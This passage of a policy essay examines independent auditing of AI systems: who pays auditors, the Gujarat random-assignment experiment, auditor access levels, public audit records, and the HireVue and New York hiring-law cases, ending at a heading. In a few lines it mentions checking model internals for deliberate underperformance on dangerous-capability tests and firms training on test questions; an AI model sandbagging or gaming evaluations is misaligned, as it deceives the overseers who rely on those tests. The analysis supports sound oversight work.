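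Brundage and colleagues also say that payment should never depend on the result, and SB 813, California's legislation on private AI assessors, contains such a ban. But a flat fee doesn't remove an assessor's hope of being hired again. Working unpaid doesn't make an assessor independent either, because a research group that tests unreleased models needs the developer to give it access to the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can create pressure to soften criticism, even if nobody at the developer mentions it.

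Share ownership is another problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models own part of a company that makes them. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. The paper's compromise is to bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

An auditor with no financial ties to a company can still miss a serious danger if it falls outside the audit's scope. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) recounts that TÜV India had audited the facility against a supplier code of conduct that did not cover structural soundness. Even a fully independent auditor who kept to that code would have had no reason to inspect the pillars.

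An audited company should have some say over the report, because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and respond to preliminary findings at set points, with its responses kept on record. The company could point out that the auditor tested an old version of its agent, but it could not remove the word "serious" from a finding to protect sales.

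### How bias arises without fraud

Nearly all commercial certification follows the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This can bias results even if every auditor is honest, because the company can choose an auditor whose honest opinion is likely to be favorable.

Suppose our firm's agent is a borderline case that any competent auditor would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. If the firm picks one auditor at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting a certificate. But if it can get informal views from three auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them would pass the agent is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The firm's chance of a certificate more than doubles even though every auditor gives an honest opinion. The bank sees the one pass and doesn't learn that the firm consulted other auditors. In practice auditors tend to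 agree with each other, so the gain from shopping around would be smaller.

Repeat business gives auditors another reason to lean towards approval. A certifier that refuses our firm may lose the surveillance visits and the recertification as well as the current job, and a reputation for strictness may drive away other potential clients. The certifier also has a reputation with buyers to protect, but this usually influences it less. The firm learns immediately whether its auditor was strict, while the bank may never find out, even if the agent later goes wrong.

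Competition can also push the price of an audit below what a proper one costs. A firm that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for an extra week of testing that might uncover a fault. Faveri and Auld call this danger a race to the bottom, in which competition gives companies flexibility and choice but lowers the overall quality of audits.

Credit ratings are the best-known example. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that then failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate bias from ordinary error. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt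 securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and that the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. The other found that the ratings an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which they would be paid upfront for ratings. An agency that has already been paid loses less by giving a low rating. But the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency, so the agreement addressed only part of the problem.

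### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

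Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. They left 240 under the normal arrangement and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
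3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. This put different pollutants on the same scale. If a pollutant's repeat readings had a standard deviation of 40 units, and the auditor reported 90 where the college found 130, the score would be −1. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results.

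Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the normal arrangement, without warning the auditors. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably looked more believable than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, the share of false passes was about 6 per cent, 23 percentage points lower.

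The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The higher fee alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while auditors earned about 21,000 more on average under the new arrangement. An auditor who wanted only the money could have kept the higher fee and invented the numbers as before.

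The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also give good reasons to think that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat visits. Without repeat visits, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

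### What AI certifiers could copy

A scheme owner could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund, neither of which requires anyone to know the truth about our firm's customer-service agent. The firm would pay its fee to the scheme, which would randomly choose an auditor qualified to assess such agents and pay that auditor a fixed amount.

Repeat checks need something that two people can measure separately, and AIUC-1's adversarial tests come fairly close. In one respect they are easier to recheck than factory smoke, because a scheme can keep a copy of the exact agent that the first team tested, while a chimney's emissions change every day. But chance affects the results. If an agent gives way to 2 per cent of attacks of a certain kind, two honest teams that each try 1,000 attacks could report 1.4 per cent and 2.6 per cent. A scheme would therefore have to compare an auditor's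 results over many rechecks before cutting the auditor's pay.

Many of the judgments in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can't be checked against a correct answer. If one auditor calls our firm's risk assessment adequate and another calls it thin, their disagreement doesn't show who is right. Paying auditors to agree with each other would lead them to give the conventional answer, which might well be the lenient one.

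In some of these cases, planted faults could provide a known fact to check the audit against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A scheme owner could arrange for our firm to remove the sign-off from one update in its records, or to disable the £200 refund limit in a test copy of the agent. An auditor who regularly missed such faults would be careless or lenient. But the firm would have to keep the secret, and a firm that wanted a lenient auditor might not. The scheme could submit a fictitious company instead, but inventing several years of convincing minutes and complaints would be expensive.

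Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, an advantage that is harder to reproduce. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about 30 per cent of plants still submitted no audit in a given year. A software firm that dislikes its assigned auditor can choose another scheme, so if only one scheme owner adopts the Gujarat reforms, it may lose customers to those that don't.

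### Audits of suppliers' factories

Clothing and electronics brands have long used private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, usually against the brand's own code of conduct. These audits resemble AI certification in that the auditor must use judgement and the consequences are mostly commercial. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied which auditors record fewer violations. An earlier version, *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), drew on research into street-level bureaucrats, officials who have a good deal of discretion in applying general rules to particular people.

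Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise their earlier analysis of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. They report that audits recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for them. Audits also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the results are weaker evidence about payment than those from Gujarat. A supplier that volunteers to pay may have less to hide, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time a team returns. But together the two studies make it likely that who pays affects an audit. The supply-chain results also suggest that an AI certifier should use experienced auditors but rotate them among clients. A buyer who considers only who pays the auditors would overlook differences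 in their experience.

### When a software vendor brings the auditor

Compliance platforms increasingly act as intermediaries between companies and their auditors. They sell software that collects audit evidence, such as records of who can see customer data, and some also introduce their customers to auditors. An auditor may then depend on the platform for a steady supply of clients, even if it doesn't depend much on any single client.

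Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported in February 2026 that some vendors were promising SOC 2 reports (accountants' reports on data security) within weeks or even hours. Accountants told the magazine that this pressured audit firms to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheaper auditors, so it benefits if buyers distrust them. The vendors argue that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient, and the accountants concede that pulling evidence directly from a client's systems is better than collecting dozens of screenshots.

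The following month, an anonymous author claiming to be a former client accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of faking the process. According to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., the author alleged that Delve had generated fraudulent audit reports, invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and relied on "Indian certification mills" to approve reports without proper checks.

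Delve disputed these claims. It said its templates were only starting points, customers had to review and finalise their own material, and reports naturally overlap when companies adopt the same standard controls. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or use one from its network of independent, accredited firms. In April its founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it. One founder said the two had parted ways.

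Neither outlet reported a finding against Delve by a court or regulator. Sherry noted speculation that the author had links to a competitor. One client, the dictation company Wispr Flow, found gaps between its policies and its practice in an internal audit. This doesn't establish fraud, since many honestly audited companies would find such gaps if they looked hard. The allegations concern security and privacy compliance, not AI certificates.

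The conflict of interest exists whether or not the allegations are true. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an article on professional ethics published in April, lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. A platform might set the audit fee as part of a package, impose a deadline, claim a right to sit in on discussions between auditor and client, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. A bank that asks only whether our firm paid its auditor would miss these terms. The joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC builds on SOC 2, so the same pressures could easily affect audits of AI agents.

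### What the remedies cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators of frontier AI, requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. This helps a bank that has staff to read the disclosure and is free to choose another vendor. It would help more if firms also had to disclose which other auditors they had approached and any audits they had abandoned, since that would reveal shopping for a lenient auditor.

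A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company soon after working there, or from joining it soon after auditing it. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, so a two-year ban could exclude some of the few who know how a particular company's models work. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor from elsewhere. This exception seems sensible for frontier models but is harder to justify for ordinary customer-service agents, which many more people can test.

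Forcing companies to change auditors every few years is a popular idea. Three former heads of America's financial markets regulator supported mandatory rotation in the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation brings a new perspective, which the supply-chain study suggests is useful, but each new auditor needs time to learn the client's systems, and the company can still pick a lenient successor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false passes, which made up 29 per cent of the readings while it was in force.

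Random assignment goes further because it removes the reward for being known as lenient. But it can also send an expert in medical images to examine an AI agent that handles refunds, so the auditor has to be drawn from those with suitable qualifications. It also removes some of the reward for good work, unless auditors who do well in repeat checks get more assignments. And firms may hesitate to show their code to an auditor they didn't choose, particularly one that also works for a competitor.

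If the audited company does not pay for the audit, someone else must. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, funds run by regulators and industry levies as possible sources. They recommend research rather than any one option, and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers want accurate information about the losses they cover, but not necessarily about other harms. Business customers have a direct interest in finding faults, but if our bank pays £40,000 for an audit, every other bank can benefit without contributing. A levy avoids that problem, but somebody has to collect it and decide how much auditing is enough. Public funding frees auditors from relying on the industry's money, at taxpayers' expense, but a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed is not neutral either.

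In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* combined several of these remedies. It proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits, funded by fees from developers that opted in. It compares independent AI evaluation with car crash tests and company accounts, where nobody would accept the manufacturer's word alone. This is the closest of the AI proposals to the Gujarat experiment, because a neutral body would control both the assignment of auditors and the money.

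A developer that can opt in to the clearinghouse can presumably threaten to opt out, which would give the largest contributors some influence over it. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and sees this as a reason to have private auditors under federal oversight. But if politicians can influence an agency's tests, they may also be able to influence which auditors a federal clearinghouse accredits.

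### The case for letting the client pay

The main practical advantage of client payment is that the client is willing to pay. Our firm gains sales from the certificate, so it funds the audit without a law, a levy or a grant. It can also choose an auditor who understands its technology and can start next month. New audit firms can enter the market by offering better methods, whereas a central body might keep assigning work to the firms it already knows. For a voluntary scheme with 30 certified companies, the cost of running a clearinghouse could easily outweigh the harm from the bias it prevents.

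Defenders of the model can add that a certifier with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, and that an accreditation body or professional institute can punish it for careless work. The AICPA is trying to strengthen this kind of control without changing how auditors are paid. Accounting firms already inspect one another's work through peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, when there are signs of trouble, reviewers may now select about five of a firm's SOC 2 reports and compare them. Unlike reading a single report, comparing several can reveal identical risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients, which suggest that the auditor used a template instead of assessing each client.

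This check is cheap and sensible, but it catches lazy auditors more easily than lenient ones, who could write five quite different reports and still give each client the benefit of every doubt. Duflo and colleagues also expect repeat checks to have only weak effects as long as companies choose their own auditors. The threat of being struck off had not kept Gujarat's auditors honest before the experiment, and such a threat does little if nobody rechecks the readings.

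For an agent that answers questions about opening hours, it is probably good enough if the firm pays the auditor a flat fee, the auditor does no consulting for the firm, and other auditors occasionally review its work. For an agent that moves money, the firm should still pay, but the scheme owner should choose the auditor and a second team should repeat a fifth of the tests. If repeating a test costs about as much as running it the first time, the repeats would add around 20 per cent to the testing bill. Our firm might still prefer an easier scheme, but the bank can refuse certificates from any auditor the firm chose itself.

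## How much must an auditor see, and how much must the public see?

Even an auditor that our firm neither chose nor paid can judge only what it gets to examine. If it can only chat with the customer-service agent, it will learn almost nothing about how the firm handles complaints. How much the auditor sees does not determine how much the public can read afterwards. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might spend two weeks with the firm's engineers, minutes and complaints log, and the bank might still see only a one-page certificate. A researcher with an ordinary customer account could publish every message and reply, but would have seen nothing else.

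An auditor needs enough access to check each claim behind the certificate without relying on the company's word. The public needs far less, but it needs to know which claims the auditor checked, how, and what the company withheld. Developers of the most capable models have often fallen short on both. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that developers sometimes didn't name their evaluators.

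### What each kind of access is good for

The least a company can give an auditor is query access, which lets the auditor send messages to a system and read the replies. This can be enough to find a bias that is visible in the outputs. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of California's bill on AI auditors by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the committee adds that testers who see only the outputs struggle when many variables feed into a decision, as in college admissions. If our firm's agent refuses a refund, the cause might be the customer's order history, the wording of the complaint or a fault, and a tester would need the agent's records to tell which.

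| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim the auditor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Messages to the system and its replies | The agent won't give one customer's address to another |
| A version without safeguards | The model with its filters switched off | The model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon even if the filters failed |
| Model internals | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activity as it answers | The model isn't deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities |
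| Training records | Data sources, training runs and use of computing power | The developer trained the model only on licensed music |
| Logs | Records of real conversations and of changes to the system | The agent wrongly refuses at most 2 per cent of valid refund requests |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts of how they work | Engineers run the tests before they sign the release form |
| Board papers | Minutes and the documents behind decisions | Directors knew about a fault and delayed the release |

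Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An auditor can count wrong refusals in a log if the log is complete. Looking inside a model for signs of deliberate underperformance is still closer to research than to routine inspection. Auditors learn most by comparing sources. The firm's records may show two signatures under every update, while an engineer casually mentions that nobody has run the tests since May. Brundage and colleagues list casual conversations with employees, alongside formal interviews, as a useful form of access.

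Our firm can't offer everything in the table because it rents its language model, and only the model's developer has the weights and the training records. An auditor of the agent therefore has to trust what the developer says about them, or rely on a separate audit of the developer if there is one.

Companies have good reason to be careful with access, because anyone who steals a model's weights has most of the product and can run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on company premises or on monitored laptops, with different people seeing different parts. The same arrangements should prevent the company from watching the tests, since it could otherwise prepare its model for the next ones. Software that protects both sides' secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that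 were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier AI companies. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust.

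At level 1, the auditor examines one system for a few weeks, or at most a few months. It can query several versions of the system, switch some safeguards off, read selected documents and interview key staff. It largely believes what the company tells it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a safety policy that nobody follows.

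A level 2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor sees samples of training logs, records of past incidents, the company's full written argument that the system is safe, and some of what happens inside the model. It repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can report, for example, that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own rules for this release. It still assumes that the samples were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving it.

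At level 3, auditors stay for years, have full access to every model and may look into anything. They assume only that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude that the company had not secretly carried out any large training runs. Level 4 is for readers who think the company would cheat whenever it could. Its methods come partly from arms control and include unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and tests of the computer chips.

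The paper's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 feasible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and they counted that review among the first examples. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect secrets, so it should be feasible now if they did. They guessed that level 3 would become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, provided that large investments started soon.

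The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, because it matches the best current practice and costs the least. For the most advanced companies, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal. A leading developer runs many systems, including internal ones with fewer safeguards than the public product. A level 1 auditor could correctly report that the flagship chatbot was well controlled without learning of a riskier model used only by the company's engineers. The paper also argues for higher levels where a mistaken audit would do more harm or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

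This seems right for the largest companies, since $1 million is only a thousandth of a billion-dollar research budget. It would make no sense for our firm, which could never recover the cost of even a level 1 audit from sales of a refund agent. But the firm's auditor could still copy the most useful feature of each level, a statement of what the auditor took on trust.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ties access to the individual release instead. Under its proposal, evaluators might get only query access for a minor update, and a partial view of the model's internals when its abilities increase sharply. This would save effort on routine releases. But someone has to decide that an update is minor before the evaluators have tested it, and the developer will usually know the most about it.

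### From a bare certificate to a full report

A company can publish as little as the certificate or as much as everything the auditor wrote.

| What the public gets | What a reader can check | Reasons not to publish more |
|---|---|---|
| Bare certificate | Who passed the company, and against which standard | Hardly any, though the company may not want customers to notice what it left out |
| Certificate with scope | Whether the audit covered the product, version and site the reader cares about | Customers may misread a minor fault, and competitors may advertise it |
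| Summary | What the auditor did and concluded, in outline | Companies may prepare for the tests described, and competitors may learn how the product works |
| Redacted report | Whether the evidence shown supports the conclusions | The missing passages may contain working attacks, trade secrets or the names of staff who spoke frankly |
| Full report | The auditor's whole argument | Publishing the test questions and raw records as well would ruin the tests and expose customers |

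A summary is much more useful if it includes a few numbers. Suppose our firm reports that testers found no leaks of account data. If they held 300 conversations, the agent could still be leaking data in about 1 per cent of all its conversations, because at that rate testers would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no leaks (0.99^300). With 3,000 test conversations, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.1 per cent. Over a million conversations, the first limit allows up to about 10,000 leaks and the second about 1,000. The calculation works only if the test conversations resemble real ones, so the reader also needs to know how the testers chose them.

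The concern about security is strongest for specific faults that nobody has fixed. Burglars could use a report that the agent reveals addresses to anyone who claims to be a courier. But this justifies only a delay in publishing the finding, not permanent secrecy, because the scheme can publish it once the firm has fixed the fault.

Gaming is harder to deal with, because a test permanently loses its value once everyone has read it. If a scheme published its 500 standard questions about refunds, a firm could train its agent to answer those 500 without teaching it to handle any others. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting recognisable data among the questions so that auditors can later tell whether a company broke its promise. A scheme can publish the number and type of its questions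 while keeping the wording secret.

Commercial secrecy is the easiest of these concerns to abuse. Trade associations opposing a California bill on AI auditors argued that auditors should owe companies a duty of confidentiality. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their letter, which lists "shareholder interests" among the things this duty should protect. Almost any bad finding could hurt shareholders, so a duty that broad could prevent auditors from disclosing the findings the public most needs to see.

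Too much publicity can also discourage companies from having an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing consultancy ORCAA, told The Markup in *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) that potential clients' lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix. She said this was the most common reason she didn't get a job. The Markup also found that nondisclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports.

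Different readers can get different versions of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The auditor's confirmation matters because a company's own summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a false impression. SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require yearly audits of large frontier developers, let state officials read the audit reports, and require developers to publish high-level summaries.

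### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. ORCAA audited the software for bias in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use, in which ready-made assessments rated early-career applicants on qualities such as adaptability. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest.

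ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a researcher in AI fairness and groups that represented minority and neurodivergent applicants. It found, with several reservations, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit did not cover the assessments that HireVue builds for particular clients. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case, so the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It also took HireVue's word for which planned improvements the company had made.

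When HireVue announced the result in a January 2021 press release, it replaced the opening "The" of ORCAA's finding with its own name in brackets, so that a conclusion about some of its assessments read as if it covered all of them (HireVue, 2021). HireVue explained in the next sentence that the audit concerned early-career applicants, but called this "a representative use case", which ORCAA had specifically declined to do.

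Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticised HireVue for citing an audit that "supposedly exonerated its algorithms from bias", in an article reproduced by Low (2021) in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Anyone could check this by comparing HireVue's press release with ORCAA's eight-page document, but they had to sign a legal agreement to see the latter, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, and most people who read the press release presumably didn't do so.

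HireVue can partly defend its choice of case, because if the case was unusually hard and the software did well, it might do at least as well in easier ones. But custom assessments predict different things, such as sales, and may learn from a client's own records, so success with the ready-made assessments is weak evidence that the custom ones work.

Even readers who signed the agreement could check very little. ORCAA's report explains how HireVue calculates the adverse impact ratio, which is the pass rate of the least successful group divided by that of the most successful. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. HireVue treated a ratio above 0.8 in a large enough sample as showing no practically significant bias. The report doesn't give the ratios for any real assessment.

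The report also describes a fix that a reader can't evaluate. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score, and did so more often for some ethnic groups than for others. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then had the software score these answers, which closed the gap. But the report does not show whether those applicants did better or worse as a result.

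HireVue's chief data scientist told HR Brew that the company's audit was "very different" from the one at pymetrics, a rival whose auditors examined source code (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). An employer who knew only that both companies had been independently audited would have missed this difference. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own".

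### New York's compulsory audits

New York City tried to solve the problem of unpublished audits with Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and tell applicants about the tool. Employers that break the law face civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

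Few employers appear to have posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, of which 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for applicants. Employers have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, so when one has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided the law doesn't apply, or uses no such software.

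The city's own inspectors did little better. The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The audit criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the Comptroller's team found 17 more, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the findings republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

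The audits that employers do post can also be hard to interpret. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), posted on the bank Standard Chartered's website, treats the software as if the law covered it but takes no position on whether it does. BABL AI also makes the company responsible for ensuring its documents contain no misrepresentations. Stating this openly helps readers see what the auditor took on trust.

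DCI Consulting carried out another posted audit using data from several employers that share a tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a small employer and a large one use the same tool. At the small employer it passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. At the large one it passes 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they pass 51 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.96. A woman applying to the small employer would read the pooled result, which suggests that the tool passes women and men at almost the same rate.

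A voluntary scheme has one advantage over the city, because its operator knows exactly which companies hold its certificates. The operator can publish every record in one register instead of leaving each company to post its own, so a missing record would mean that the company has no certificate.

### Who decides what an assessor may publish?

Developers of frontier models have mostly set their own terms for outside assessors. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes practices its members use or are considering. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most useful. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements and receive "only the minimum information necessary". The report says assessors should describe their methods clearly and be open about their limitations,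 but it doesn't include a right to publish.

These terms make sense for a specialist whom a developer hires to help its safety team, but they are less suitable for someone whose job is to reassure outsiders. The Forum itself notes that replicating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts. If the developer sets the minimum, an assessor may never learn what is missing, and the public may not hear about it even if the assessor does find out.

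In a framework for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed much more openness. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, get access to its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and of any main claims they disagreed with. They couldn't disclose confidential information but could otherwise publish largely what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

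The proposal also contains a good test for redactions. A reader of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. Under this test, a developer could black out the wording of an attack, but not the fact that the attack usually worked.

Anthropic wants governments to require this by law, but only of very large developers and only for catastrophic risks, so the proposal wouldn't cover our firm's refund agent. It also leaves room for argument, because someone has to decide what counts as confidential or as a reasonable answer. But evaluators have already shown that this kind of review can work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw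 some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a finding that a certificate alone could not have conveyed. The risk may still have been low, but Anthropic had not shown that it was.

Anthropic's own practice also shows why someone else should review redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company redacted an incident that its own model, Claude, had judged important and suitable for publication in some form. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not asked for one.

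### A minimum public record

A voluntary scheme can't force companies to apply, and an open-ended right to publish might scare many of them away. It would probably do better to fix the contents of a short public record in advance, so that a company knows before the audit what everyone will be able to read. For our firm's agent, with invented results, the record might contain:

1. **People.** The certification body and the lead auditor, who chose and paid them, and any other work they have done for the firm.
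2. **Scope.** The text version of the agent, its model version, its tools and its £200 refund limit. The firm left out the voice version.
3. **Requirements.** The edition of the standard and its main thresholds, such as wrongly refusing at most 2 per cent of valid refund requests.
4. **Access.** Twelve days of work, with queries, code, six months of logs and five interviews. The auditor asked for the board's minutes and did not get them.
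5. **Trust.** The auditor did not check the model developer's account of its training data.
6. **Results.** No leaks in 3,000 ordinary conversations. Fourteen of 1,000 attacks succeeded at first, and two after the firm's fixes, which the auditor retested.
7. **Disagreements.** The auditor's reservations and the firm's reply.
8. **Redactions.** The subject of each omission and the reason for it, with the auditor's confirmation that the record fairly reflects the full report.
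9. **Status.** The dates of the audit and the latest retest, the changes that would end the certificate, any suspension, and an address for complaints.

All of this would fit on two pages, and a competent auditor would already have most of it. The record would give attackers little help, because it counts successful attacks without describing them. Firms would probably resist the entry on access most, because it would make their refusals public. But without it, the bank couldn't tell an auditor who read the minutes and found nothing wrong from one who never saw them.

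The scheme should also require the firm to link to the record whenever it advertises the certificate, and let the auditor publicly correct any misleading description of the findings. Under these rules, ORCAA could have pointed out that it had never said HireVue's case was representative, and readers could have checked the record without signing anything.

The bank will need more than two pages before it connects the agent to its payment system, and it can ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The bank's customers don't have that bargaining power, so they may have only the public record.

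## Who answers when a certificate is wrong?

A certifier that wrongly passes an AI agent may have to explain itself to the firm that paid it and the body that accredited it, but rarely to the people the agent harmed. Those people can complain and sometimes sue, though courts have disagreed about what a certifier owes to people who aren't its clients. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that create new ways to discipline AI auditors but give injured people no new right to compensation.

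### What accountability requires

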